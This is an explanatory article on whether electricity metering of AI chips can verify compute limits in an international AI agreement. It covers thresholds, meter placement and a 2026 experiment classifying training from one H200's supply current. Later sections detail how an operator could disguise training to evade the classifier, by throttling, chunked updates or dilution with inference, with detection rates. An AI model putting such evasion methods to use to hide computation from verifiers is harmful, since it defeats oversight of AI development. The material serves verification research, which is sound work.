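# What power monitoring can and cannot verify about AI computing

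## What a compute agreement asks a verifier to check

In AI governance, power monitoring means measuring the electricity that AI chips draw in order to infer what they are computing. If governments agree to limit how they develop AI, each will want a way to verify the others' compliance without relying on trust, and a power meter is one of the simpler instruments an inspector could use. Whether the readings would reveal enough depends on what the agreement forbids.

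An article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and security policy, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation and allow the run to be monitored. Both would continue to develop AI, with warning of the other's progress. Laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach.

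### Chips, operations and thresholds

The relevant chips are processors such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 or Google's TPUs, which do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel and exchange data with neighbouring chips at high speed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring these chips, distinguishes them from the graphics cards in gaming computers by this communication speed.

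A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Chips can also calculate with integers, and they work faster when each number takes up fewer bits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites specifications that give an A100's peak as 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose cores, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. How many operations a machine can do therefore depends on the format.

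Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors, and apply the changes. They repeat this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Inference is computation that runs a finished model. In a language model it has two phases, called prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

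Regulators count training operations because the total is a rough proxy for what a model can do, as the research group Epoch AI explains. The best-known threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It required companies to report to the federal government on models whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

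A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical peak, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Training typically achieves closer to half of peak, so a little over three weeks is more realistic. About 80,000 A100s, working on 16-bit numbers at half of peak, would take three months to reach the same total.

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California adopted the same 10^26 threshold in a law that its governor signed that September. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training on an existing model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The National Law Review reports that the law places its heaviest duties on developers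 with annual revenues above $500 million and requires a state department to review the definitions every year. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. More models will exceed any fixed threshold as computing grows, so Epoch AI expects regulators either to cope with a large number of qualifying models or to keep raising the threshold.

An agreement that relies on power meters would have to specify whether it limits all the operations that chips execute or only those the training algorithm requires. The two totals differ because developers often save memory during training by having chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. A power meter's reading reflects the repeated operations too, whereas a developer's own tally may leave them out.

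### One question that is really six

These reporting rules leave the counting to the developers themselves. For an agreement between rivals that will not do, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the point bluntly: without visibility into how operators use their chips, nobody can verify or enforce a threshold. The party that needs this visibility is the verifier, an inspectorate or foreign government. The party under inspection is the operator, the company or state that runs the chips. "Is the operator complying?" is too broad a question for any one instrument, and it breaks into at least six:

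- Does the verifier know of all the chips? Meters on every declared data centre reveal nothing about an undeclared one.
- Where are the chips? An accurate inventory goes out of date if the operator can move hardware unnoticed.
- Are the chips training a model, serving a finished one, or doing something else, such as simulating the climate?
- How much computation ran? A threshold is a number, so the verifier needs at least an upper limit on the total.
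- Was it the declared work? An operator could declare one job and run another on the same chips, either in its place or alongside it. Undeclared work of this kind is hidden computation.
- Which model did the work serve, and for what purpose? Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware, and differ at most in code and data.

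Some agreements need fewer than all six answers. For the declaration rule between Washington and Beijing, a verifier mostly needs to know about the chips, the training and the totals. For a rule that developers must test dangerous models before releasing them, a verifier needs to know which model ran, and a count of operations is little help with that.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the problem differently but covers the same ground. The verifier has to establish that declarations of AI chip use are accurate and the declared uses follow the rules, and also that no large undeclared uses exist in known or hidden data centres. Accuracy and legality are separate because an operator might honestly declare a deployment that lacks a required approval and hope that nobody notices. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips running for several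 months. These methods mostly can't check smaller efforts.

The division also shows where a regime will fail, because a cheater will choose the violation least likely to be discovered. Suppose a verifier would catch a falsely declared training run nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten. A careful cheater would use a hidden data centre and be caught about three times in ten. Better meters in the declared buildings would not raise that rate.

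### Who controls what

Shavit models the cheater as a "covert adversary", a term from computer security for a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only while still appearing to comply. Such an operator lets inspectors into the data centre and hands over its declarations, having prepared for the visit. It is harder to detect than an operator that refuses to cooperate, because refusal is visible and, as Baker and colleagues note, a treaty could treat it as a violation in itself.

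In the threat model of Kimpson and colleagues, the operator controls nearly everything in the building. The operator chooses the workload, the values that the chips multiply, the number formats, the clock speeds and the idle states, and also controls scheduling and the software that reports on the chips. The verifier therefore can't trust on-chip telemetry (a chip's own readings of power, temperature and utilisation), the most convenient source of evidence, because the operator can fake readings or replay old ones. In an agreement between states, even the chip's manufacturer may be on the operator's side.

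The verifier controls only its own instruments. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator cannot forge the meter's readings, which in practice requires seals, cameras, inspections and checks for unmetered cables or generators. They also assume that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. The meter measures the energy that the chips consumed, and some other job could have consumed it.

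Operators also have reason to fear that a foreign meter could be used to spy on them. According to the War on the Rocks article, a monitor who studies inventories, network traffic and utilisation could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. Power readings are probably less revealing than a copy of the code, though not harmless. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the sensor designs, that operators take apart a random sample of the devices, and that inspectors read the logs on site under supervision.

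### Detection rates and false alarms

No instrument of this kind gives certain answers, so its quality depends on two rates. The detection rate is the share of violations it catches, and the false-alarm rate is how often it flags an operator who is complying. Any instrument can reach a perfect detection rate by flagging everyone, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong, because most operators will probably be complying most of the time. Suppose five of 1,000 data centres are breaking the rules, and a test has a 95 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The test will flag about five violators and about ten honest operators, so two alarms in three are wrong. If the verifier runs the test every day, each honest operator can expect three or four false alarms a year.

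Repeating a test also helps detection. If each day gave an independent chance, a test that detects a forbidden run on only one day in five would almost certainly detect it within two months. But the days may not be independent, because a disguise that works on Monday will usually work on Tuesday. In that case, watching for longer adds much less than this calculation suggests.

How many errors to tolerate is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, partly because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as the War on the Rocks article points out. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the treaty signed that year did not cover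 underground tests. For AI, Baker and colleagues propose a series of escalating responses to an ambiguous finding, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the cluster. This would let a verifier tolerate a fairly high false-alarm rate at the first step, where the operator only has to provide an explanation.

### From stored weights to six layers

The early proposals did not centre on power. In Shavit's scheme, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights, and inspectors would check that retraining from the transcript produces the weights in the snapshot. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

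Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If 1 per cent of an operator's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. The scheme's weak point is that it requires security features that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already on the market in 2023 lacked.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) surveyed ways of detecting unauthorised development and left unauthorised deployment to future work. Later that year, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how to locate AI chips, rule out a large training run on known chips, and confirm that tests of a model are authentic. To rule out a training run, they described a form of bookkeeping in which the operator registers what its chips did, the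 verifier checks the entries, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. They doubted that power readings could distinguish one kind of work from another against a determined state, but thought it might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, which would provide correctly labelled examples. They saw more promise in limiting the data connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity for text inference but too little for large-scale training.

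Baker and colleagues then arranged the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully built. The first is security features inside the AI chips, such as hardware that signs a record of what it ran. These would give the clearest view of the computation, but chip security has a mixed track record, and a flaw in the silicon may be impossible to repair after manufacture. Two more layers use separate devices. Network taps copy some of the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors record physical quantities such as power draw. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. Governments could start on these soonest, but nobody knows how well they would detect cheating by a small, loyal team.

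Power meters belong to the analogue-sensor layer, where their role is limited to helping account for computing inside known data centres. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use them. A verifier can count the hours that chips were active, assume that the declared work ran efficiently, and ask for an explanation of any surplus hours. It can convert measured energy into an estimate of operations. It can also compare the detailed pattern of power draw with the pattern the declared work should produce. All three methods have unsolved problems. For instance, efficient use is hard to define because a chip's utilisation can range from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the job.

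Other parts of the layer have to cover what power monitoring cannot verify. Re-execution, in which the verifier reruns samples of the declared work on hardware it trusts, tests whether the declarations are true. Tracking chips from factory to scrapyard addresses the problem of hidden data centres. Labelling a workload "training" or "inference" from its power draw is only a supplement, according to Baker and colleagues, because it is too coarse to complete any of their verification goals alone.

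### Why power attracts interest

Given these limits, power monitoring is appealing for two reasons. Every operation uses energy, so an operator cannot compute without drawing current, and the total energy used sets some limit on the total work. A verifier can also measure power without relying on any chip or program that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues contrast this with on-chip telemetry, which a verifier could trust only with tamper-resistant circuits and monitoring firmware that do not yet exist. Existing data centres could use external meters without redesigned chips.

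Facilities already meter their electricity, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates facility power as only a coarse proxy that cannot, without other signals, distinguish AI training from work such as molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Experiments from later in 2026 test finer measurement. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified the class of work on a single NVIDIA H200 chip from its power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests detection in a simulated data centre whose operator tries to hide the training. A verifier still cannot simply convert a meter reading into a count of operations, because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator sets.

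## How computation shows up in power, and where a meter can sit

The power a chip draws depends on its speed and voltage as well as on how much arithmetic it does. Engineers approximate it with a short formula:

P = αCV²f + P₀

P is the power in watts. C is the chip's capacitance, which determines how much charge its wires and transistors hold at a given voltage. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of clock cycles per second. α (alpha) is the activity factor, the share of the capacitance that charges up in an average cycle. Charging the whole capacitance once takes CV² of energy from the supply, so charging a share α of it f times a second takes αCV²f watts. P₀ is static power, which comes mainly from current that leaks through the transistors even when they aren't switching.

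The chip's design fixes C, but the other quantities change while the chip runs. Voltage has a large effect because the formula squares it, and a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage. If an operator lowers both by 10 per cent, the first term falls by 27 per cent. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) reports that slowing the clock on NVIDIA A100s running trained language models cut peak power by up to 20 per cent and performance by at most 7 per cent.

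A power meter measures only P. The same reading could come from most of the chip working slowly or from a smaller part of it working fast. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock frequency, which would also let the verifier infer the voltage and leave activity as the main unknown.

An idle chip draws power, but far less than a busy one. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded 72.5 watts from an idle H100 and 696 watts from one under a stress test, just below its rated maximum of 700. A verifier can therefore tell a busy chip from an idle one fairly easily, but needs to see how the power changes over time to say anything about what a busy chip is doing.

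### A training step, on one chip and on thousands

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of data through the model and measures the error in the output. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to calculate how a change in each weight would affect that error. Both phases are mostly matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic circuits busy and the power high. The optimiser update then changes the weights. It does little arithmetic per number fetched from memory, so Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit it. In their recordings from an H200, the update is quieter than the rest of the step. Inference has no backward pass or update.

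Patel and colleagues followed these phases in fine-tuning runs on a single server with eight A100s, reading each chip's power ten times a second through its own software. With RoBERTa, a small language model, a step took about a second. Power dipped slightly halfway through, between the forward and backward passes, and more deeply at the end, while the chips waited for one another. In that last dip, RoBERTa's power fell to 75 per cent of the chips' rated maximum, GPT-NeoX's to 50 per cent, and Flan-T5's to 20 per cent, which is no more than an idle chip draws.

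A large training run spreads each batch over thousands of chips. After the backward pass, the chips have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step, so they all compute and pause at the same time. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training racks, an H100's power draw falls by about 80 per cent within milliseconds when the chips start combining results. If 50,000 H100s running at full power did this at once, the facility's load would fall by 28 megawatts, then recover as soon as the next step began.

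The rate at which this cycle repeats is the run's iteration cadence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* puts it at about once a second and simulates runs with between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second. That rate is typical for a synchronous run, but the cadence varies. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 production jobs whose power swings repeated anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds.

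Grid measurements provide some evidence of such cycles. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year-long record kept by Dominion, a utility in Virginia, in which data-centre load rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first thought the swings were a grid stability fault. Cheerla attributes them to the rhythm of the workload, although no one can tell from a grid record which job caused them.

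*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) points out that the swings add up across a facility only if most of its chips work on one job. When a facility runs several smaller jobs, their swings partly cancel out because each job has its own rhythm. Patel and colleagues studied production clusters at a large cloud provider and found that the power draw of training clusters could change by 37.5 per cent of provisioned capacity within two seconds. The largest change for inference clusters was 9 per cent.

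Some training leaves a much less regular power trace. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports a square wave for deep networks but a flat line for shallow image-recognition networks. When Vercellino and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 64 H100s, total power varied between roughly 12 and 48 kilowatts, particularly when the run paused to generate test images, which is inference even though it happens during training. When the same team fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 70B, the rhythm of the training steps appeared only after about three minutes of loading.

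### Serving a model

Inference draws power in a different pattern. In *POLCA*, an earlier version of the Microsoft team's work, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) measured a power spike at the start of each request, often above the chip's rated maximum and usually shorter than a second. The spike occurs during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, and the lower, steadier draw that follows occurs during decode, when it generates the answer. Longer prompts raised the spike, while longer answers extended the steady phase without raising its power. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes the same flat decode power on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, so the contrast is not limited to the A100s that Patel and colleagues tested.

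A commercial service handles requests that arrive from many users at different times, so the prefill spikes on different servers rarely coincide, and the cluster's total power draw is much smoother than any one server's. Over a day, the total follows demand, rising when users are awake and falling at night.

A busy server's power also stops rising with its output. Vercellino and colleagues ran Llama-3 70B on one server with four H100s and two CPUs, which had a combined power rating of 3.52 kilowatts. The server drew about 0.42 kilowatts when idle and levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts under a steady 25 prompts a second. In a separate series of short tests, average power stopped rising somewhere below 100 prompts a second, while the number of tokens generated kept rising beyond that. A verifier with only the power readings would see a fully occupied server in all the faster tests and could not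 tell which one generated the most tokens.

### From the supply cable to the grid

How much of this a verifier sees depends on where the meter sits and how often it takes readings. A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to follow a repeating pattern. Averaging a reading over a whole cycle removes the pattern.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports power readings taken once a minute from a server with eight H100s. The median was 7.92 kilowatts while the server trained a language model to answer questions about images, and 7.97 kilowatts during a stress test that repeatedly multiplied matrices and trained nothing. At one reading a minute, the two are practically the same. The team also trained an image classifier twice, for 200 passes over the same data each time. Processing more images at once raised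 the median power from 4.68 to 6.26 kilowatts, but it shortened the run so much that the total energy fell from 123 to 30 kilowatt-hours. So neither the power level nor the total energy indicates how much training took place.

The table below starts with a single card and moves outward along the electrical wiring. Its last row covers buildings where several companies share that wiring. *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) showed that one tenant of such a building can track the others' power use.

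| Measuring point | Speed of reading | What the reading loses | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply cable of one card | 10 million readings a second on one H200 (Gargiulo and Kulp) | All the other chips. This probe also misses any change slower than 34 cycles a second, including the steady level | The operator |
| Rack | One reading a minute (Latif and colleagues); one every two seconds for a row of racks (Patel and colleagues) | The individual chip, whose draw merges with that of fans, memory and ordinary processors | The operator |
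| Facility feed | About 10 readings a second, as a realistic assumption (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*) | The individual job, and changes faster than about a twentieth of a second | The operator, and the building's owner if that is another company |
| Grid connection | 30 or 60 readings a second (Cheerla) | As for the facility feed, plus the reason for a change | The utility and, between states, probably its government |
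| Shared wiring | A running estimate with a delay of about a second (Islam and Ren) | The individual server and job | Nobody, if the observer is already a tenant |

A meter closer to the hardware can miss things that a more distant one measures. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a card's supply cables responds only to rapid changes in current. It can distinguish the phases of a training step, but it cannot measure how much energy the card used, and a rhythm of one cycle per second is far below its frequency range. A verifier who wanted to measure both the phases and the total energy would need a second instrument or a different kind of probe.

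As the meter moves farther from the chip, the fastest changes in power are the first to disappear. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but according to Cheerla, the server's power supply holds its input current steady for one or two cycles of the mains. At the scale of a facility, no rise or fall takes much less than 50 milliseconds. A pattern that repeats once a second is still easy to detect there, but the operator can smooth it out with batteries or software, as some do to protect the grid.

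The instruments operators already have are mostly too slow. Patel and colleagues list one reading every one to five seconds from a server's controller and one every two seconds from a row of racks. Neither would reliably show a pattern that repeats every second, and both instruments belong to the operator. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* finds in simulation that two readings a second are enough if each averages over no more than half a second. This requirement is modest, but the verifier would have to install a new meter to meet it.

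Grid recorders are fast enough, but they register a change in power without its cause. When a facility's draw drops, a job may have ended or the building may have switched to its own batteries, and Cheerla notes that the two can look identical from outside. Some utilities have their own reasons to watch the frequencies at which training cadences fall. Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, limits a large computing site's power swings to 10 megawatts in that range, between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. Such limits mean that someone outside the site is measuring these frequencies, but they also give an honest operator a reason to flatten the signal a verifier would look for.

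Islam and Ren's method works without permission from the companies being observed. On a prototype of a small shared data centre, the observer's estimate of the neighbours' power use had a correlation above 0.90 with their actual use, where 1 is a perfect match. The method would be of little use against a developer with its own building. A verifier who relied on it would also be gathering intelligence in secret, and could hardly present the readings to a treaty secretariat as coming from an agreed inspection.

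### Independence and consent

Claims about external meters often confuse two properties. A reading is independent if it reaches the verifier without passing through the operator's hardware or software. It is unilateral if the verifier can obtain it without the operator's permission. On-chip telemetry is neither. Readings from a meter that the verifier clamps onto a cable inside the data centre are independent but not unilateral.

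*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, by Gargiulo and Kulp, blurs this distinction. Its abstract says a verifier can observe the power signal "without the operator's cooperation", but its discussion says the probe needs physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. Amodo Design provided the H200 used in the experiment, so the researchers did not have to get access from an unwilling owner. The phrase is accurate in the sense that the operator does not have to report anything and can disguise the signal only by changing the computation, but a verifier still needs the operator's permission to take the reading.

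*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* is worded more carefully and refers to sensors that do not require trust in the operator. In its threat model, the verifier specifies, installs and owns the meter, while the operator controls even the power equipment between the chips and the meter. An inspectorate could get these terms only through a law or a treaty.

The verifier most obviously needs the operator's cooperation when installing the meter. Metering a single card requires opening the server, while metering the facility feed requires working in a high-voltage electrical room and confirming from the wiring plans that no other cable supplies the chips. The verifier then has to guard the meter for as long as the agreement lasts.

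Calibration is easier to overlook. The verifier needs examples of what is normal at a site to know what counts as suspicious there. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* suggests using either recordings known to contain no training or artificial traces that the verifier generates from the recordings it has. Recordings known to contain no training are hard to get when only the operator can vouch for them. The operator could run an agreed workload while inspectors watch, but this would require considerable cooperation.

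Researchers have also not yet demonstrated independence in every case where they assume it. Kimpson and colleagues estimate how much computation could escape a power meter, but they took their readings from a counter on the chip and list a retrofitted meter on the power feed as a next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* likewise describes its account of what would reach an external meter as a prediction until someone measures the same load on the chip and at the meter simultaneously.

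Moving the meter outside the fence changes whose consent the verifier needs. That consent may be hard to get even within one country. The computer scientist Andrew Chien said at a 2025 workshop that data centres' resistance to sharing data could hinder closer coordination with the grid (National Academies, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions*, 2025). In an agreement between rival states, the utility answers to the same government as the operator, and that government may even own the utility.

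External meters can still be useful, since governments consent to inspections when they sign a treaty. But because the meters require consent, power monitoring can't be used to check on a country that hasn't agreed to inspections.

### What a close meter gives away

Operators have good reason to care where the meter goes. A side channel is an unintended physical signal, such as heat, a magnetic field or a change in current, that carries information about what a device is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used side channels to recover the architecture of neural networks, their weights, and text belonging to a model's users. The weights are the most valuable of these, because anyone who has all of them and knows the architecture has a working copy of the model. Leaked user text would harm people who are not party to the agreement.

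These attacks relied on detailed signals from particular devices, and a meter on a facility's feed collects far less. Even a slow meter, though, shows roughly how much hardware is running and when a large run starts and stops. The cadence of the power draw depends on the size of the model, the size of the batch and the way the chips are connected, so a rival could narrow down all three. Companies treat even coarse figures as sensitive. Latif and colleagues observe that developers publish less about their hardware now that its operation may be a competitive advantage, and Patel and colleagues published only part of their production data, and on a relative scale. There is also a security risk. Islam and Ren worried that a hostile tenant who knew when its neighbours drew the most power could time an attempt to overload the building's supply.

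A deliberately slow meter would reduce the risk of leaks, because information it never captured cannot leak later. An A100 goes through about 700 million clock cycles in half a second at the top speed that Patel and colleagues list, so a reading averaged over that time retains almost nothing about any individual calculation. The verifier would also lose detail, since Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the useful pattern on a single card at frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, all of which a slow meter would discard.

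If a verifier needs the faster signal, it could process the readings on site. A sealed computer next to the meter would run an agreed analysis and delete the recording, and inspectors would take away only the result. The operator would then have to be sure that the computer keeps and transmits only the result, and the verifier would have to be sure that the operator has not altered the computer. The joint vetting that Baker and colleagues propose for sensors could cover this computer too.

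The result could be as little as a yes or a no. One answer a day comes to 365 bits a year, about as much as 45 characters of plain text. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up more than a trillion bits. Limiting the output this way protects secrets only if both sides fix the question in advance, because a verifier that could rewrite the analysis each day could ask about a different secret each time.

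However, a "yes" alone is a poor basis for an accusation, because some alarms will be false and an honest operator would have no evidence to examine or rebut. The parties could keep recent recordings in a sealed on-site store that neither can open alone, and open it only when they dispute an alarm. This would give the operator a way to clear its name, with a small risk that someone steals the recordings.

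## Recognising training from one chip's supply current

A probe on a single card's supply cables gives a verifier a more detailed signal than any other external meter. The main evidence of what that signal reveals comes from an experiment that Gargiulo and Kulp published in September 2026. They tested whether the current alone shows if a chip is training a language model, running one, or doing work unrelated to AI.

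The experiment used one NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-centre card, and a Rogowski probe, a coil that goes around a cable and responds to the magnetic field of a changing current. The probe took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The card ran seventeen openly available language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters. Each model was used for inference and three kinds of training: ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of weights; and gradient accumulation, which goes through several batches of data before each change to the weights. Each of these four jobs was recorded ten times per model, giving 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings cover twenty-five non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying memory, Fourier transforms and leaving the chip idle.

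For any one model, fine-tuning, LoRA and inference used the same batch size, so the classifier could not tell them apart by batch size. However, the inference runs covered only prefill, in which the chip processes prompts, and never generated an answer. A commercial service spends much of its time generating answers (decode), so the recordings leave out a large part of what an honest operator's chips would be doing.

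### How the classifier decides

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses two random forests in sequence. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which labels a recording by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its measured properties. The forest's output is the most common label. The first forest separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates the recordings labelled as AI into training and inference.

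The forests use thirty numbers calculated from each recording. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, meaning how much of the current's variation is fast and how much is slow. Fourteen of these each give the share of the variation in one frequency band between 20 Hz and 8 MHz. The other eight describe how the strength of the current rises and falls over the five seconds, such as how often the pattern repeats and how much of the recording is quiet.

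None of the thirty features depends on the absolute size of the current, so doubling every reading in a recording would leave them all unchanged. Size is a poor guide to the kind of work, partly because an operator can cap the card's power, and this probe misses the steady level anyway. The operator's settings can still affect the classifier, because a slower clock stretches the pattern in time, which lowers its frequencies.

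The clearest sign of training is the optimiser update at the end of each step, which inference lacks. During the update the current drops, and the remaining variation is concentrated at low frequencies. The rest of the step is harder to distinguish from inference because it consists of much the same matrix multiplications. An operator can't improve the model without the update, but can change how it appears in the current.

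### Results on undisguised work

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier by cross-validation. They divided the models into five groups, fitted the classifier to four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each group held out in turn. They therefore never tested the classifier on a model used to fit it. Averaged over several such divisions, it labelled 97 per cent of recordings correctly, getting about 30 of the 930 wrong.

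Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the others. Here 510 of the 930 recordings are training, so a classifier that answered "training" every time would be right 55 per cent of the time. For this reason the researchers also report a score called macro-F1. It starts from two quantities for each class. Precision is the share of recordings with a given label that really belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class that the classifier finds. F1 combines them:

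F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so the 170 inference recordings carry the same weight as the 510 training ones. A classifier that always answered "training" would have an F1 of 0.71 for training and zero for the other two classes, giving a macro-F1 of 0.24. The actual classifier scored 0.955, slightly below its accuracy, which suggests that it had higher error rates on the smaller classes. Mislabelling inference as training would raise a false alarm against an honest operator.

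The researchers then discarded some of the readings to test whether a slower instrument would work. With 256 times fewer readings, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 94.6 per cent and macro-F1 was 0.928. At twice that rate, accuracy was 92.1 per cent, the lowest of any rate tested, so some of the difference is probably noise. Discarding readings loses little because over 98 per cent of the variation in the current typically lies below 20,000 cycles a second, in both training and inference. A verifier could therefore use an instrument no faster than a digital audio recorder, though that is still thousands of times faster than a facility meter that takes ten readings a second.

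The 930 recordings can't establish a false-alarm rate low enough for continuous monitoring, because only 420 of them contain no training. Even a classifier that labelled all 420 correctly could have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 0.7 per cent. A day contains 17,280 five-second intervals, so at that rate a single card would produce about 120 false alarms a day. A verifier would presumably wait for several suspicious recordings in a row before acting. Gargiulo and Kulp's data can't show how well that would work, because each recording lasts five seconds and contains only one workload.

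### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp next acted as an operator who disguises training as inference. They made another 680 recordings, covering four types of disguise on all seventeen models. The table gives detection rates for a classifier trained only on undisguised work, and for a "hardened" one also trained on the three disguises not under test. It also gives the loss of training throughput, measured in tokens per second against ordinary fine-tuning of the same model.

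| Type of disguise | Detected by the original classifier | Detected by the hardened classifier | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95 per cent intervals that allow for differences between the seventeen models. The throughput losses are the lowest and highest among four models. An operator who loses 28 per cent of throughput needs about 1.4 times as many chip-hours for the same training, and one who loses 69 per cent needs more than three times as many. The figures understate the loss for diluted LoRA, because the operator also gives up LoRA's speed, which is normally much higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, and because adjusting only a few weights restricts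 what the model can learn.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the hardened classifier on a disguise it had no examples of, which is a harder test than a new model. When they instead gave it examples of all four disguises and tested it on new models, it detected diluted LoRA 86–100 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 48–88 per cent with familiar models and an unfamiliar disguise.

Testing a classifier on disguises left out of its fitting data is also fairer. A verifier can record as many models as it likes, but it can't record a disguise that nobody on its side has thought of, and a careful operator would look for one. If the same disguise appears in both the fitting data and the test data, a high score mostly shows that the classifier recognises disguises it was fitted on. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) holds out whole strategies for the same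 reason when testing classifiers that use a chip's own readings.

Even this test is easier than an inspection would be. Two of the four disguises involve dilution, so learning one helps a classifier recognise the other. No test combined a new disguise with a new model.

The thirty numbers summarise a whole recording, so a brief optimiser update hardly changes them. An additional rule searches for the update directly, by looking for a short, deep dip in the current in which low frequencies dominate. If it finds one in a recording that the forests labelled as inference, it changes the label to training. The rule raised the hardened classifier's detection of diluted LoRA to 98–100 per cent.

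That figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to catch diluted LoRA. It shows that a verifier who knows about a disguise can often find a way to detect it, but not how well the classifier would handle a new one. They also set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their own recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did add some false alarms.

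None of the disguises was adapted to the detector, either. An operator with a copy of the detector could keep adjusting a disguise until the detector missed it. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that a treaty verifier should expect this, because rival states would each insist on inspecting the detector before agreeing to it. In the tests on chips' own readings, a hardened classifier detected the most difficult disguise designed with knowledge of an earlier version only 43 per cent of the time.

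### The same classifiers on new workloads

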